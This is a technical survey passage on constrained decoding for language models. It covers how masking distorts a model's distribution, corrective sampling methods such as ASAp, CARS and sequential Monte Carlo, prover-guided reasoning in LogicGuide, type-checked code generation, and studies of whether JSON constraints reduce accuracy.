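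The last row of the table shows the model's own distribution among the strings that satisfy the rule. It keeps the model's relative preferences, so *bx* stays 12 times as likely as *ax*. With L for the set of permitted strings, the formula is

Q(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), summed over the strings v in L

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named the task of sampling from Q in their paper *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it wrote about 90% of the time. Then they used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings starting with 1. Only 30% of the outputs then ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0, the mask allowed only 00000.

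Masking can produce odd prose for the same reason. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, had a model continue "The Fed says" without using words longer than five letters. One masked output was "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but the model then couldn't finish the word.

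### Learning from earlier samples

In *rejection sampling*, the simplest way to sample from Q, the model writes complete texts without a mask and software discards those that break the rule. In the *ax* and *bx* example, 39% of the texts pass, so each accepted text takes about 2.6 attempts on average (1/0.39). Parys and colleagues note that in many structured tasks fewer than 1% pass, which means more than 100 attempts on average for each accepted text.

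Software could also build a text token by token and still follow Q exactly if it knew, for each partial text u, the probability c(u) that the model would go on to satisfy the rule unaided. It would choose the next token t with a probability proportional to

P(t | u) × c(ut)

where ut is the text with t added. In the example, c(a) = 0.05 and c(b) = 0.9, so the first token gets the weights 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is the right ratio. Masking amounts to replacing c with 1 whenever a completion exists. Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is impractical for a real language model.

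Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from the texts it has already produced. It starts with ordinary masking, and after each text it works backwards and subtracts the probability of the forbidden tokens it encountered. If the first text is *ax*, the algorithm finds that only 5% of the probability after *a* is permitted, so it lowers its estimate of c(a) from 1 to 0.05. For the next text, the weights are 0.03 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, so *a* has a probability of 7%. Once the algorithm has also produced *bx*, its estimate of c(b) falls to the correct value, 0.9, and it samples from Q exactly.

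Real texts have far more branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the model Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. They compared the average probability of the sampled texts with its target value and summed the squared errors. ASAp reduced the total from 2.26 to 1.24 on string-manipulation programs and from 1.85 to 0.80 on loop invariants, but the total rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on six sentence-parsing problems. On some problems the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

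Sampling closer to Q did not reliably produce more correct programs. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 of its samples were correct, compared with 363 under masking, because the mask happened to favour the model's most likely output. Even with exact sampling from Q, correctness depends on how the model distributes probability among the valid strings.

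ASAp is slow when there are many ways to break the rule, because it has to discover each error before it can exclude it (*Approximately Aligned Decoding*, 2024). *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp took 18.87 seconds per valid sample on one test grammar, while masking and the paper's own method, SHIM, took 1.7 to 4 seconds. On a full grammar for the database language SQL, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single sample, while SHIM needed 3 to 4 seconds because it uses a small correction model trained once, in advance.

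CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, combines ASAp's memory with rejection. It lets the model write without a mask, but records every forbidden continuation along the way, even when the finished text is valid, and removes its probability from later attempts. If the first attempt in the example starts with *a*, CARS records that only *x* may follow *a*, just as ASAp does. The next attempt starts with *a* 7% of the time and with *b* 93% of the time. Unlike ASAp, CARS does not force an *x* after *b*, so a tenth of the attempts that start with *b* fail. The accepted texts *ax* and *bx* therefore occur in the exact ratio of 1 to 12 even before CARS has explored *b*.

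CARS uses computation on rejected attempts, though these become rarer as its record grows. Parys and colleagues used it to generate test files for the database software SQLite. In some cases, plain *adaptive rejection sampling*, which excludes only the errors it has already drawn, still rejected more than 99% of its attempts after 1,000 samples. CARS rejected between 70% and 95% after 100 samples, so it needed roughly 3 to 20 attempts per accepted file. That may be acceptable to someone who wants thousands of varied test files, but a user waiting for a single answer gets little benefit from a record that improves later samples.

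### Weighted texts in parallel

*Sequential Monte Carlo* methods correct the distribution within a single request by writing several texts side by side. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat these steps until every text is complete:

1. *Extend* each text by one token, using a mask.
2. *Reweight* each text by multiplying its weight by Z, the share of probability on the permitted tokens at that step.
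3. *Resample* by drawing a new set of texts with probabilities proportional to the weights. Texts with low weights tend to disappear, and copies of texts with high weights replace them.

The weights undo the distortion because masking divides a string's probability by the product of its Z values, and the weight multiplies it by the same product. In the *ax* and *bx* example, sampling ten texts with masking would produce about six copies of *ax*, each with weight 0.05, and four of *bx*, each with weight 0.9. The total weights are 0.3 for *ax* and 3.6 for *bx*, or about 8% and 92% of the sum.

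In Lew and colleagues' example, the model puts most of its probability after "mortg" on letters that the mask forbids. Z is therefore small, so the text loses most of its weight and resampling probably drops it. One continuation from their version of the method begins "it will buy $100B in debt per month".

With a finite number of texts, the result only approximates Q. If all ten texts start with *a*, for instance, weighting cannot recover *bx*. Loula and colleagues note that, with weighting alone, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the masked distribution and the target. Resampling often reduces this number considerably because it stops using computation on texts that have become unlikely.

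The method can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. For text-to-SQL, Loula and colleagues check whether the columns in a query belong to the tables it uses. In the planning task, the model has to write the goal of a given plan, and the software simulates the plan to check whether it reaches that goal. The table shows results for ten texts at a time with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first two columns give accuracy, and the last gives a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1.

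| Method | Text-to-SQL | Planning goals | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.531 | 0.063 | 0.132 |
| Masking with a grammar | 0.559 | 0.086 | 0.189 |
| Masking, with weights applied at the end | 0.597 | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| Weights, resampling and slow checks | 0.620 | 0.419 | 0.577 |

Applying the weights helped a little on two tasks and made no significant difference on planning goals. The full method did much better on planning goals and molecules, but it also used slow checks that the grammar couldn't express. It needed more computation because it generated ten texts instead of one and ran the slow checks, which rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

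### Checking only the tokens that the model draws

Building a mask for an arbitrary rule can be slow because the software has to test every token in the vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) apply rejection to single tokens instead of whole texts. Their software draws a token from the model's distribution and tests only that token. If the token breaks the rule, the software excludes it and draws again. This step is faster than building a full mask, but it leaves masking's distortion in place because the accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking.

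Correcting the distortion requires Z, which the software no longer knows because it has not tested every token. It therefore keeps drawing until it accepts a second token, which serves only to estimate Z. The estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance and n is the number of rejections in both rounds. Suppose that *y* is the only alternative to *x* after *a*. The true Z is 0.05. The software draws *y* first 95% of the time, which gives an estimate of (1 − 0.95) / 2 = 0.025. In 4.75% of cases it draws *x* and then *y*, and the estimate is 0.5. In the remaining 0.25% it draws *x* twice, and the estimate is 1. Single estimates are rough, but their average is exactly 0.05, which is enough for the weights in a sequential Monte Carlo method to remain correct on average.

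Lipkin and colleagues usually had to test only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, their method took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 seconds for a full mask, with about the same accuracy. The method is faster when the model already tends to follow the rule, because fewer tokens are rejected.

They then used the estimates to weight and resample five texts at a time. Compared with drawing one text without the correction, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 90.3% on JSON documents and from 18.0% to 52.8% on planning goals. Time per problem rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds on JSON and from 0.8 to 2.6 seconds on planning. Part of the gain comes from having several attempts. Writing ten unconstrained texts and discarding the invalid ones reached 84.5% on JSON, but only 20.5% on planning goals.

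The correction made no measurable difference on molecules or pattern matching. Lipkin and colleagues explain that the checks for these tasks permit a partial text only if it has a valid completion, while their other checks permit some that have none. Much of the improvement on JSON and planning goals may therefore come from removing these dead ends rather than from restoring the model's relative probabilities for valid texts. Restoring those probabilities can still matter, though. In Loula and colleagues' text-to-SQL experiment, the mask permitted only the beginnings of grammatical queries, and weighting the finished texts still raised accuracy by about four percentage points.

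## Generation that admits only valid inference steps

A grammar can make a model write well-formed formulas, but a well-formed formula may not follow from anything. To exclude invalid steps as well, software can take the mask from a prover. The prover and the model then take turns:

1. The prover holds the premises and everything derived from them so far. It lists the statements that follow in one step.
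2. The model writes one of these statements, because the mask blocks every token that would lead to anything else.
3. The prover adds the new statement to its facts and updates the list.

If the premises are "all birds can fly" and "Pingu is a bird", the only new fact on the list is "Pingu can fly", so the model must write it. In longer problems the list has more entries, and the model's probabilities determine which one it writes.

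### LogicGuide

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents LogicGuide, an early system of this kind first released in 2023. Most proof assistants are designed to check proofs that someone has already written, but LogicGuide's prover, Peano, can also list every valid next step.

The mask applies only inside blocks marked by double square brackets. Elsewhere the model writes ordinary English, and it chooses when to open a block, following examples in its prompt. Each block starts with one of six labels. Three declare objects, properties and relations, and the other three state an assumption (*axiom*), set a goal (*goal*) and draw a conclusion (*infer*).

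One problem from ProofWriter asks whether a certain mouse is green. GPT-3.5 Turbo's solution includes these blocks:

| Label | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| axiom | (visits mouse tiger) | The mouse visits the tiger. |
| axiom | (visits x tiger) → (visits x mouse) | Whatever visits the tiger visits the mouse. |
| axiom | (visits x mouse) → (blue x) | Whatever visits the mouse is blue. |
| goal | (green mouse) | Is the mouse green? |
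| infer | (visits mouse mouse) | So the mouse visits itself. |
| infer | (blue mouse) | So it is blue. |
| infer | (green mouse) | So it is green, and the answer is "true". |

The last step uses another of the problem's rules. The order of the steps matters, because the list includes "the mouse is blue" only after the model writes that the mouse visits itself.

In the axiom and goal blocks, the mask enforces only correct syntax, because Peano can't check whether a formula matches the English sentence. Enforcing syntax still helps, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote malformed formulas, such as ones missing a bracket, in 11.5% of 400 problems when Poesia and colleagues turned the syntax mask off.

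Poesia and colleagues applied the mask to models on OpenAI's servers through an option that lets customers raise the scores of chosen tokens enough to force the model to pick one of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat interface could not resume an unfinished message, so the software had to request a new one after each correction. The model sometimes began the new message with an apology for the interruption, even in the middle of a block that accepted only formulas, but it nearly always recovered.

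### Accuracy and believable conclusions

Poesia and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. PrOntoQA problems take one to five steps to solve, and their rules can be true, false ("every composite number is prime") or about invented creatures such as wumpuses.

With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved nearly all the PrOntoQA problems, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from chance level to 80%. LLaMA 13B gained between 10% and 20% on PrOntoQA problems with false or invented rules. It did worse with the guide than without it on problems with true rules, where common sense was enough, and on ProofWriter, where its formulas were often inconsistent. A third set had 60 problems about what a calendar assistant may, must or must not do. GPT-3 improved from 61.6% to 80.0%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66.7% to 78.3%. Overall, Poesia and colleagues report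 gains of up to 35%.

The guided models also wrote out a formal version of each problem, and the unguided models did not. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the mask from the effect of formalizing the problem.

The guide also reduced *content effects*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One test argument concludes that some librarians are healthy because some librarians are happy and some happy people are healthy. It has the same invalid form as the argument about penguins in Antarctica. Without the guide, the models accepted most arguments with believable conclusions and scored close to chance on them. With the guide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were right almost every time, whether the conclusions were believable, absurd or about invented things. LLaMA 13B was right 60% to 77% of the time.

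Some of the bias remained in the unmasked text. In one problem, the rules implied that Sam, a snake, was also a sheep. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote this in a block, then wrote in English that it contradicted Sam's being a snake, and stopped the derivation.

These models date from 2022 and 2023. Current models make far fewer errors on short puzzles, so the size of the gains is out of date. LogicGuide's failures are more useful to study, because most come from parts of the problem that the mask does not cover.

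### Errors that the mask does not cover

In another ProofWriter problem, one rule was that whoever visits the squirrel chases the lion. LLaMA 13B formalized it as "if the squirrel visits the lion, then the lion chases". The lion did visit the squirrel, so Peano would have listed the conclusion that the lion chases itself if the formula had been right, but instead it had nothing to list. LLaMA 13B wrote that the lion does not chase the lion and incorrectly answered "false".

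Mistranslations more often blocked a proof than led to a false one. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, usually because they had dropped a "not". When the list of valid steps ran out, guided models declined to answer in 78% of cases, while unguided models usually guessed. The guided models declined even though none of the examples in the prompt showed them doing so.

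A false premise does more damage than a garbled one, because it doesn't interrupt the proof. Given "all birds can fly", LogicGuide would permit "Pingu can fly" and block the true sentence "Pingu cannot fly", even if the model had given it a probability of 0.99. A checker that runs after generation would also reject the true sentence, but the reader could see that the model's output had contradicted the premises.

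The English sentences between the blocks aren't guaranteed to be correct either. In one solution, GPT-3.5 Turbo derived that the cow chases the cat, then wrote in English that the cow does not chase the cat. Next it derived that the *squirrel* does not need the cat, paraphrased this as the *cow* not needing the cat, and said it had proved the goal. Its answer was correct, but the proof needed two more steps. Poesia and colleagues could detect such cases because Peano records whether a proof has reached its goal. They suggest that the model also give its final answer in a block, which it could open only after proving or refuting the goal.

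### Training on certified solutions

Separating certified from uncertified answers is useful in training. In the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) method, a model trains on its own solutions that reached the right answer. This works poorly for true-or-false questions, because a guess is right half the time and the model learns from bad reasoning.

Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B, each on 200 PrOntoQA problems, and tested the model on new ones. They compared three ways of choosing the solutions:

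| Training solutions | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unguided, right answer | No meaningful improvement |
| Guided, right answer | From 72% to 80% after one round |
| Guided, right answer, goal formally proved or refuted | Up to 86% |

They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own solutions to formal puzzles, then tested it on ReClor, a set of questions from law and business school admission tests. These questions are hard to formalize, and the model never used the guide on them. It scored 52.5% before training, 58.3% after training on unguided solutions and 65% after training on guided ones. Training on unguided solutions therefore produced nearly half of the improvement. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the answer format, since in one example the untrained model rejected all four options, while both trained versions picked one. The result suggests that certified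 reasoning is better training material, but it comes from a single model and a small training set. Later systems use a proof checker's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A valid step may not help answer the question. In one PrOntoQA problem, Alex is a sheep, sheep are bitter and every sheep is a vertebrate. The goal was to decide whether Alex is not bitter. Only two new facts about Alex followed at the start. One was that he is bitter, which settled the question, and the other was that he is a vertebrate. GPT-3 derived that he is a vertebrate, went on to derive that he is dull, a mammal, a snake and a cow, among other things, and reached "bitter" only on the fourteenth step.

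LogicGuide has had few direct successors. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) gives only one other example of constrained decoding for formal reasoning, NaturalProver, whose mask makes a proof use the references supplied to it. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) applies masks to a game in which planning matters much more than in these puzzles.

Ma and Hu's software tracks a chessboard, computes the legal moves and permits only tokens that spell out one of them. Nine small open models played 900 games with this mask and 900 without it against the chess program Stockfish, set to five levels of difficulty. Without the mask, 897 games ended because the language model tried an illegal move, on average after about five moves. With the mask, the models made no illegal moves but lost 898 games and drew two, even though Stockfish plays partly at random at its lowest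 level. The mask does nothing to discourage bad moves that are legal. Ma and Hu were testing legality and did not let the models reason before each move, so the models could probably have played somewhat better.

### Resolution proofs

Ma and Hu's other experiment concerned *resolution*, a method of proof in propositional logic. Every statement is a *clause*, a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. If one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, the resolution rule permits a new clause, the *resolvent*, which combines the remaining alternatives from both.

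Let 1 stand for "Pingu is a bird" and 2 for "Pingu can fly", with a minus sign for "not" and a plus sign for "or". To prove that Pingu can fly, the prover starts with the premises and the negated conclusion:

(1)  (−1 + 2)  (−2)

The only possible resolvents are (2), from the first two clauses, and (−1), from the last two. The mask therefore requires an opening bracket and then permits either "2" or a minus sign. If the model writes "2", only a closing bracket can follow. Combining the new clause (2) with (−2) then leaves an empty clause. An empty clause has no alternative that could be true, so the assumptions contradict each other and the conclusion follows.

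The task was to prove that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes if each hole holds only one pigeon. Ma and Hu gave each model 50 attempts with one and two holes, and planned 20 with three.

| Holes | Correct proofs without the mask | Correct proofs with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some, for many of the models | 100% for every model |
| 2 | None | 100% for every model |
| 3 | None | Full mask too slow; Qwen2.5 7B succeeded with a narrower one |

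In an informal test, GPT-5 solved the two-hole problem without a mask. On the three-hole problem, it wrote 74 valid steps and then a contradiction it had not derived, an error that a mask prevents.

The perfect scores show less about the models' reasoning. Resolution can always reach the empty clause when the assumptions are contradictory, and Ma and Hu's software can forbid repeated clauses. The two-hole problem has 6 variables, one for each pigeon in each hole. A clause can contain each variable, its negation or neither, so there are at most 3⁶ = 729 clauses, and even a program that chose steps at random without repeating clauses would eventually find the proof. Running such a program with the same 1,000-token limit would show how much the models' choices contributed, but Ma and Hu compare the masked models only with unmasked ones.

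By the same count, three holes give 12 variables and up to 531,441 clauses. The software must also check every pair of existing clauses for resolvents, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clauses. Ma and Hu made the problem manageable by forcing the model to end a clause as soon as it was a legal resolvent, since adding alternatives only weakens the clause. Even then, Qwen2.5 7B generated 24.7 tokens per second in its shortest proof, which had 126 clauses (7,875 pairs), and 5.5 in its longest, which had 627 (196,251 pairs).

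### Masks from a type checker

Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, finding an expression of a given type is like finding a proof of a proposition, so a type checker can take the place of a prover. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*.

Suppose a program contains a number called `num` and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. A grammar would allow `, 10)` next, but the program would not compile because `parseInt` expects a string. The software searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose arrows are operations for a path from number to string. Accessing the number's member `toString` gives a function, and calling that function gives a string, so the mask permits `.toString()`.

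Type errors accounted for 94% of the compilation errors in code from the six models that Mündler and colleagues tested. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the type mask reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on the HumanEval benchmark and by 56.0% on MBPP. The number of these programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average. The increase was 5.0% for translations from Python and 37.0% for repairs of code that had failed to compile. The median time per program increased by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The software checks only the tokens the model samples, and with Gemma 2 2B the first sample was acceptable 99.4% of the time. When Mündler and colleagues checked the whole vocabulary instead, every problem exceeded the five-minute limit.

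These gains depend on applying the mask only after a model had written a program freely and it had failed to compile. The masking software covers only part of TypeScript, so using it from the start could have spoiled programs that would otherwise have worked.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same mask to every program. When sampling mostly picked the most likely tokens, the mask lowered the share of programs that passed their HumanEval tests from 82.3% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 35.7% to 32.0% for Gemma 2 2B. The unmasked models did significantly better in nearly every comparison.

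The main reason was that the mask rejected valid code. TypeScript lets a program call a function that is defined further down in the file, but the mask does not. In one problem, Gemma 2 2B tried to call `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. The mask stopped it after `is`, and it completed the name as `isNaN`, the built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. Without the mask, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The mask would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

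Biagiola and colleagues then used TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for a complete grammar. With that grammar as the mask, Gemma 2 2B's exact matches with the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1%, while the strongest model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed at 62.5%. When they changed the grammar to forbid the optional space before the equals sign, the strongest model fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. The space doesn't affect a file's meaning, but the model normally wrote it.

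A mask that enforces a logic can cause the same problem if it excludes valid steps that the model would naturally write, even if every step it accepts is valid.

### Continuations that no program can compute

Mündler and colleagues left out some valid programs to make sure that their search would end. Every function in TypeScript has a member `valueOf`, which is itself a function with its own `valueOf`. Each use produces a more complicated type, so a full search might never finish. Their software skips the most complicated types and may therefore reject a correct but unusual expression.

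A mask can sometimes handle an infinite set of valid continuations. For example, one common rule permits going from "Pingu is a bird" to "Pingu is a bird or Q" for any statement Q. No program could list all of these continuations, but they fit a short pattern that a mask can enforce.

Calls to functions defined later are harder to handle. When the model writes `isPalindrome`, the software can't determine whether a definition will follow. Biagiola and colleagues note that it would have to accept the call and backtrack if no definition came. In the worst case, this amounts to rejection sampling.

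For some logics, no program can compute a mask that permits exactly the tokens that can still lead to a complete proof of a given statement. At the start of the proof, such a mask would permit at least one token if the statement had a proof and block every token if it had none. It would therefore decide whether the statement is provable, and no program can do that for every statement in first-order logic. LogicGuide and Ma and Hu's software avoid this problem by requiring only that the next step be valid. As a result, the model can take valid steps that don't lead to the proof, as GPT-3 did with Alex.

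Designers therefore tend to choose a small logic, in which a program can list the valid next steps, or to check whole steps after the model has written them. A checker that receives a complete formula and the name of a rule only has to compare the two. It can handle much richer logics because it doesn't have to work out whether a partial formula could still become valid. HERMES uses Lean to check steps written in English this way. The disadvantage is that the model sometimes has to rewrite a step that the checker rejects.

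*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks whole steps in logic puzzles. The model makes one small claim at a time, such as that Alice owns the cat. A program rejects the claim if it contradicts those already accepted, and otherwise fills in whatever else now follows. One version also directs the model to the unknown with the fewest remaining possibilities, which addresses the planning problem that LogicGuide left open. This version solved 97% of 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench, while the same model with an ordinary chain of thought solved none. But the full benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, and the program does much of the deduction itself. After tests on algebra problems, Usmanova and colleagues concluded that the advantage is specific to puzzles with many interlocking constraints.

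SymStep's test is also weaker than LogicGuide's, because it only requires a claim to be consistent with the accepted facts. In the earlier test-score example, a consistency check would accept "Diana is above Bob", but LogicGuide would not list it as a valid step.

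## Whether constraints make models reason worse

Researchers disagree about whether constraints reduce the number of problems a model solves. Most of the evidence concerns JSON, which developers use to pass a model's answers to other software. Requiring JSON can change the instructions in the prompt, and it may also involve a mask that stops the model from choosing some tokens, or leave the model less room to work out the answer. Many experiments changed more than one of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance.

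### The first study and a vendor's reply

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started the debate with tests of five models on reasoning and classification tasks. One reasoning task was GSM8K. Another, Last Letter, asks for the last letters of four names, so "Ada Alan Grace Emmy" gives "aney". They compared ordinary text, a prompt that asked for JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and *JSON mode*, a setting that makes a provider's model write valid JSON. Another language model extracted the final answers, so a badly formatted answer could still count. The table gives the percentage of right answers for three of the models:

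| Model | Task | Text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally hurt reasoning more, but their data also suggest other causes. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response to Last Letter put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model had to answer before it could reason. Prompt wording also affected scores, even without a mask. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked only for JSON, but 23.4% when it also specified the fields.

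Restrictions often helped with classification. In a task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right one in 41.6% of cases when it wrote text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents errors in selecting one. They also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer OpenAI feature that guarantees the output follows a given JSON schema. On all three reasoning tasks, the model did better with this feature than with a prompt that asked for JSON. Its scores with the feature were about three points lower than with ordinary text on GSM8K, three points higher on Last Letter and one point lower on the third task.

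In November 2024, .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the text and JSON prompts were too different to compare. One JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. Kurt also pointed out that JSON mode doesn't have to use a mask, although Tam and colleagues had assumed it did.

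He then reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B, using a better prompt that included a worked example. Accuracy was 78% with constraints and 77% without on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on Last Letter, and 44% and 41% on a task about shuffled objects. These differences are small, though Kurt describes them as an improvement across the board. The four-point gap on Last Letter is six questions out of 150. The results are better evidence that a mask did no harm to one model with a good prompt than that it helped. They don't show that asking for JSON is always harmless, and .txt has a commercial interest in the answer.

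Kurt also showed that measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring. He extracted answers from one set of recorded Llama 3 8B responses to Last Letter in three ways. A strict text pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, Tam and colleagues' language model gave 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns gave 61%. Many of the answers the strict pattern missed were correct but contained spaces, hyphens or quotation marks.

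### When a rule leaves no room for reasoning

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that some constraints do limit what a model can compute. One of their examples is a directed graph, which we can picture as a map of one-way streets. The question is whether a route leads from s to t, and the rule permits only a one-token "yes" or "no". The argument has these steps:

1. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation per token. Earlier theorems show that a circuit from a class called TC⁰ can do the same computation. The depth of these circuits stays constant however long the input is.
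2. If the rule permits only finitely many outputs, one of them is the longest, so the number of tokens has a limit too. A limited number of such circuits, one after another, is still a circuit of constant depth.
3. The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. If TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL. Most theorists believe that they can't, but nobody has proved it.

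Unless TC⁰ equals NL, therefore, no such model can answer correctly for every map if it has to answer at once. A longer map may need a longer search, but the model has no more layers to do it with. If the rule lets the model write before it answers, it can list the places it has reached and continue from there. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this restores what the model loses. For any computation that takes a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, some model with a fixed number of layers can carry it out under a grammar of the form

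output → reasoning, then answer

The theorem assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It concerns the worst case over inputs of every size, so it doesn't predict how often a real model fails on a map with twenty streets. It also doesn't cover a JSON object with an unrestricted text field, because the number of such objects is unlimited.

The mask isn't the source of the limit, either. A model that answers in one word because the prompt asks it to faces the same limit. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of names and numbers, where the answer is a formula. In their method, CRANE, the model reasons without a mask until it writes `<<`. The mask then enforces the grammar for formulas until the model writes `>>`, and the model can switch back and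 forth several times. These are the percentages of right answers for four of the nine models:

| Model | No reasoning, no mask | Mask throughout | Reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ 32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Comparing the second column with the third suggests that the mask barely reduced accuracy when the model wasn't reasoning anyway. Across all nine models, accuracy ranged from one point lower with the mask to five points higher. Most of the gap between the masked models and the reasoning ones therefore seems to come from the lack of reasoning.

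CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unmasked reasoning, probably partly because of better syntax. With Qwen2.5 Math 7B, the share of well-formed formulas rose from 82% to 94%. All methods had a limit of 600 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model like QwQ, so the scores may understate what such models could do.

### Writing a draft first

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, attribute the loss to the shift in probabilities that a mask causes. A standard measure of such a shift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. Under a mask, that ratio is 1/Z for every permitted token, where Z is again their total probability, so the divergence at one step is

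log(1/Z)

At each step, take the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives the permitted tokens. Reddy and colleagues call the sum of these values over all the steps a "projection tax". With natural logarithms, a step adds about 0.1 if the total probability is 0.9 and about 3.0 if it is 0.05.

Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft and then generate the constrained version with the draft in its context. Once the draft contains "the total is 42", the model assigns a high probability to 42 in the answer field, so Z is close to 1 and the mask changes little. On GSM8K, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. But the model can also reason in the draft, so the gain alone doesn't show that the smaller shift in probabilities caused it.

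*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper by most of the researchers behind the matched comparison described below, combines the two stages in a single text. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software applies the mask only after that. In the later experiments, the trigger is the token that would normally end the model's text. The software intercepts it and makes the model write a JSON object containing the answer.

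The choice of trigger matters because a constraint that starts too early cuts the reasoning short. In one version of the method, this happened often enough to lower performance on GSM8K by more than 30%, but it had little effect on classification tasks, which need less reasoning.

### Valid output with the wrong content

A constraint can hide errors as well as cause them. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop (under 3 billion parameters) on 1,000 short problems each. In one condition, the prompt only asked for JSON. In the other, a mask enforced a schema with only an answer field.

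| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output fits the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer that software can use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer that fits the schema | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The masked output would score much better on a check of format alone, although the number of usable right answers hardly changed. The remaining answers, some of which had been unreadable, became readable but wrong. This is worse for the user if an unreadable answer triggers a retry and a wrong one triggers an action.

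The mask only partly explains the fall from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic without the mask, the models gave the correct answer in 32.2% of cases, but only 3.3% of cases were both correct and in the required format. The other correct outputs may have contained working that the answer-only schema didn't allow. With the mask, 5.3% were both correct and in the required format. In a smaller study of four models, Ray also enforced a schema with a field for the reasoning. Accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema and 31.5% for the prompt that merely asked for JSON. When the model solved the problem first and the answer was formatted afterwards, accuracy was 40.7%.

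Ray's most striking result comes from 200 calendar requests to Qwen2.5 1.5B. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without a mask to 48.0% with one, although every entry fit the schema in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. When a user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model wrote 180 minutes and got the rest right.

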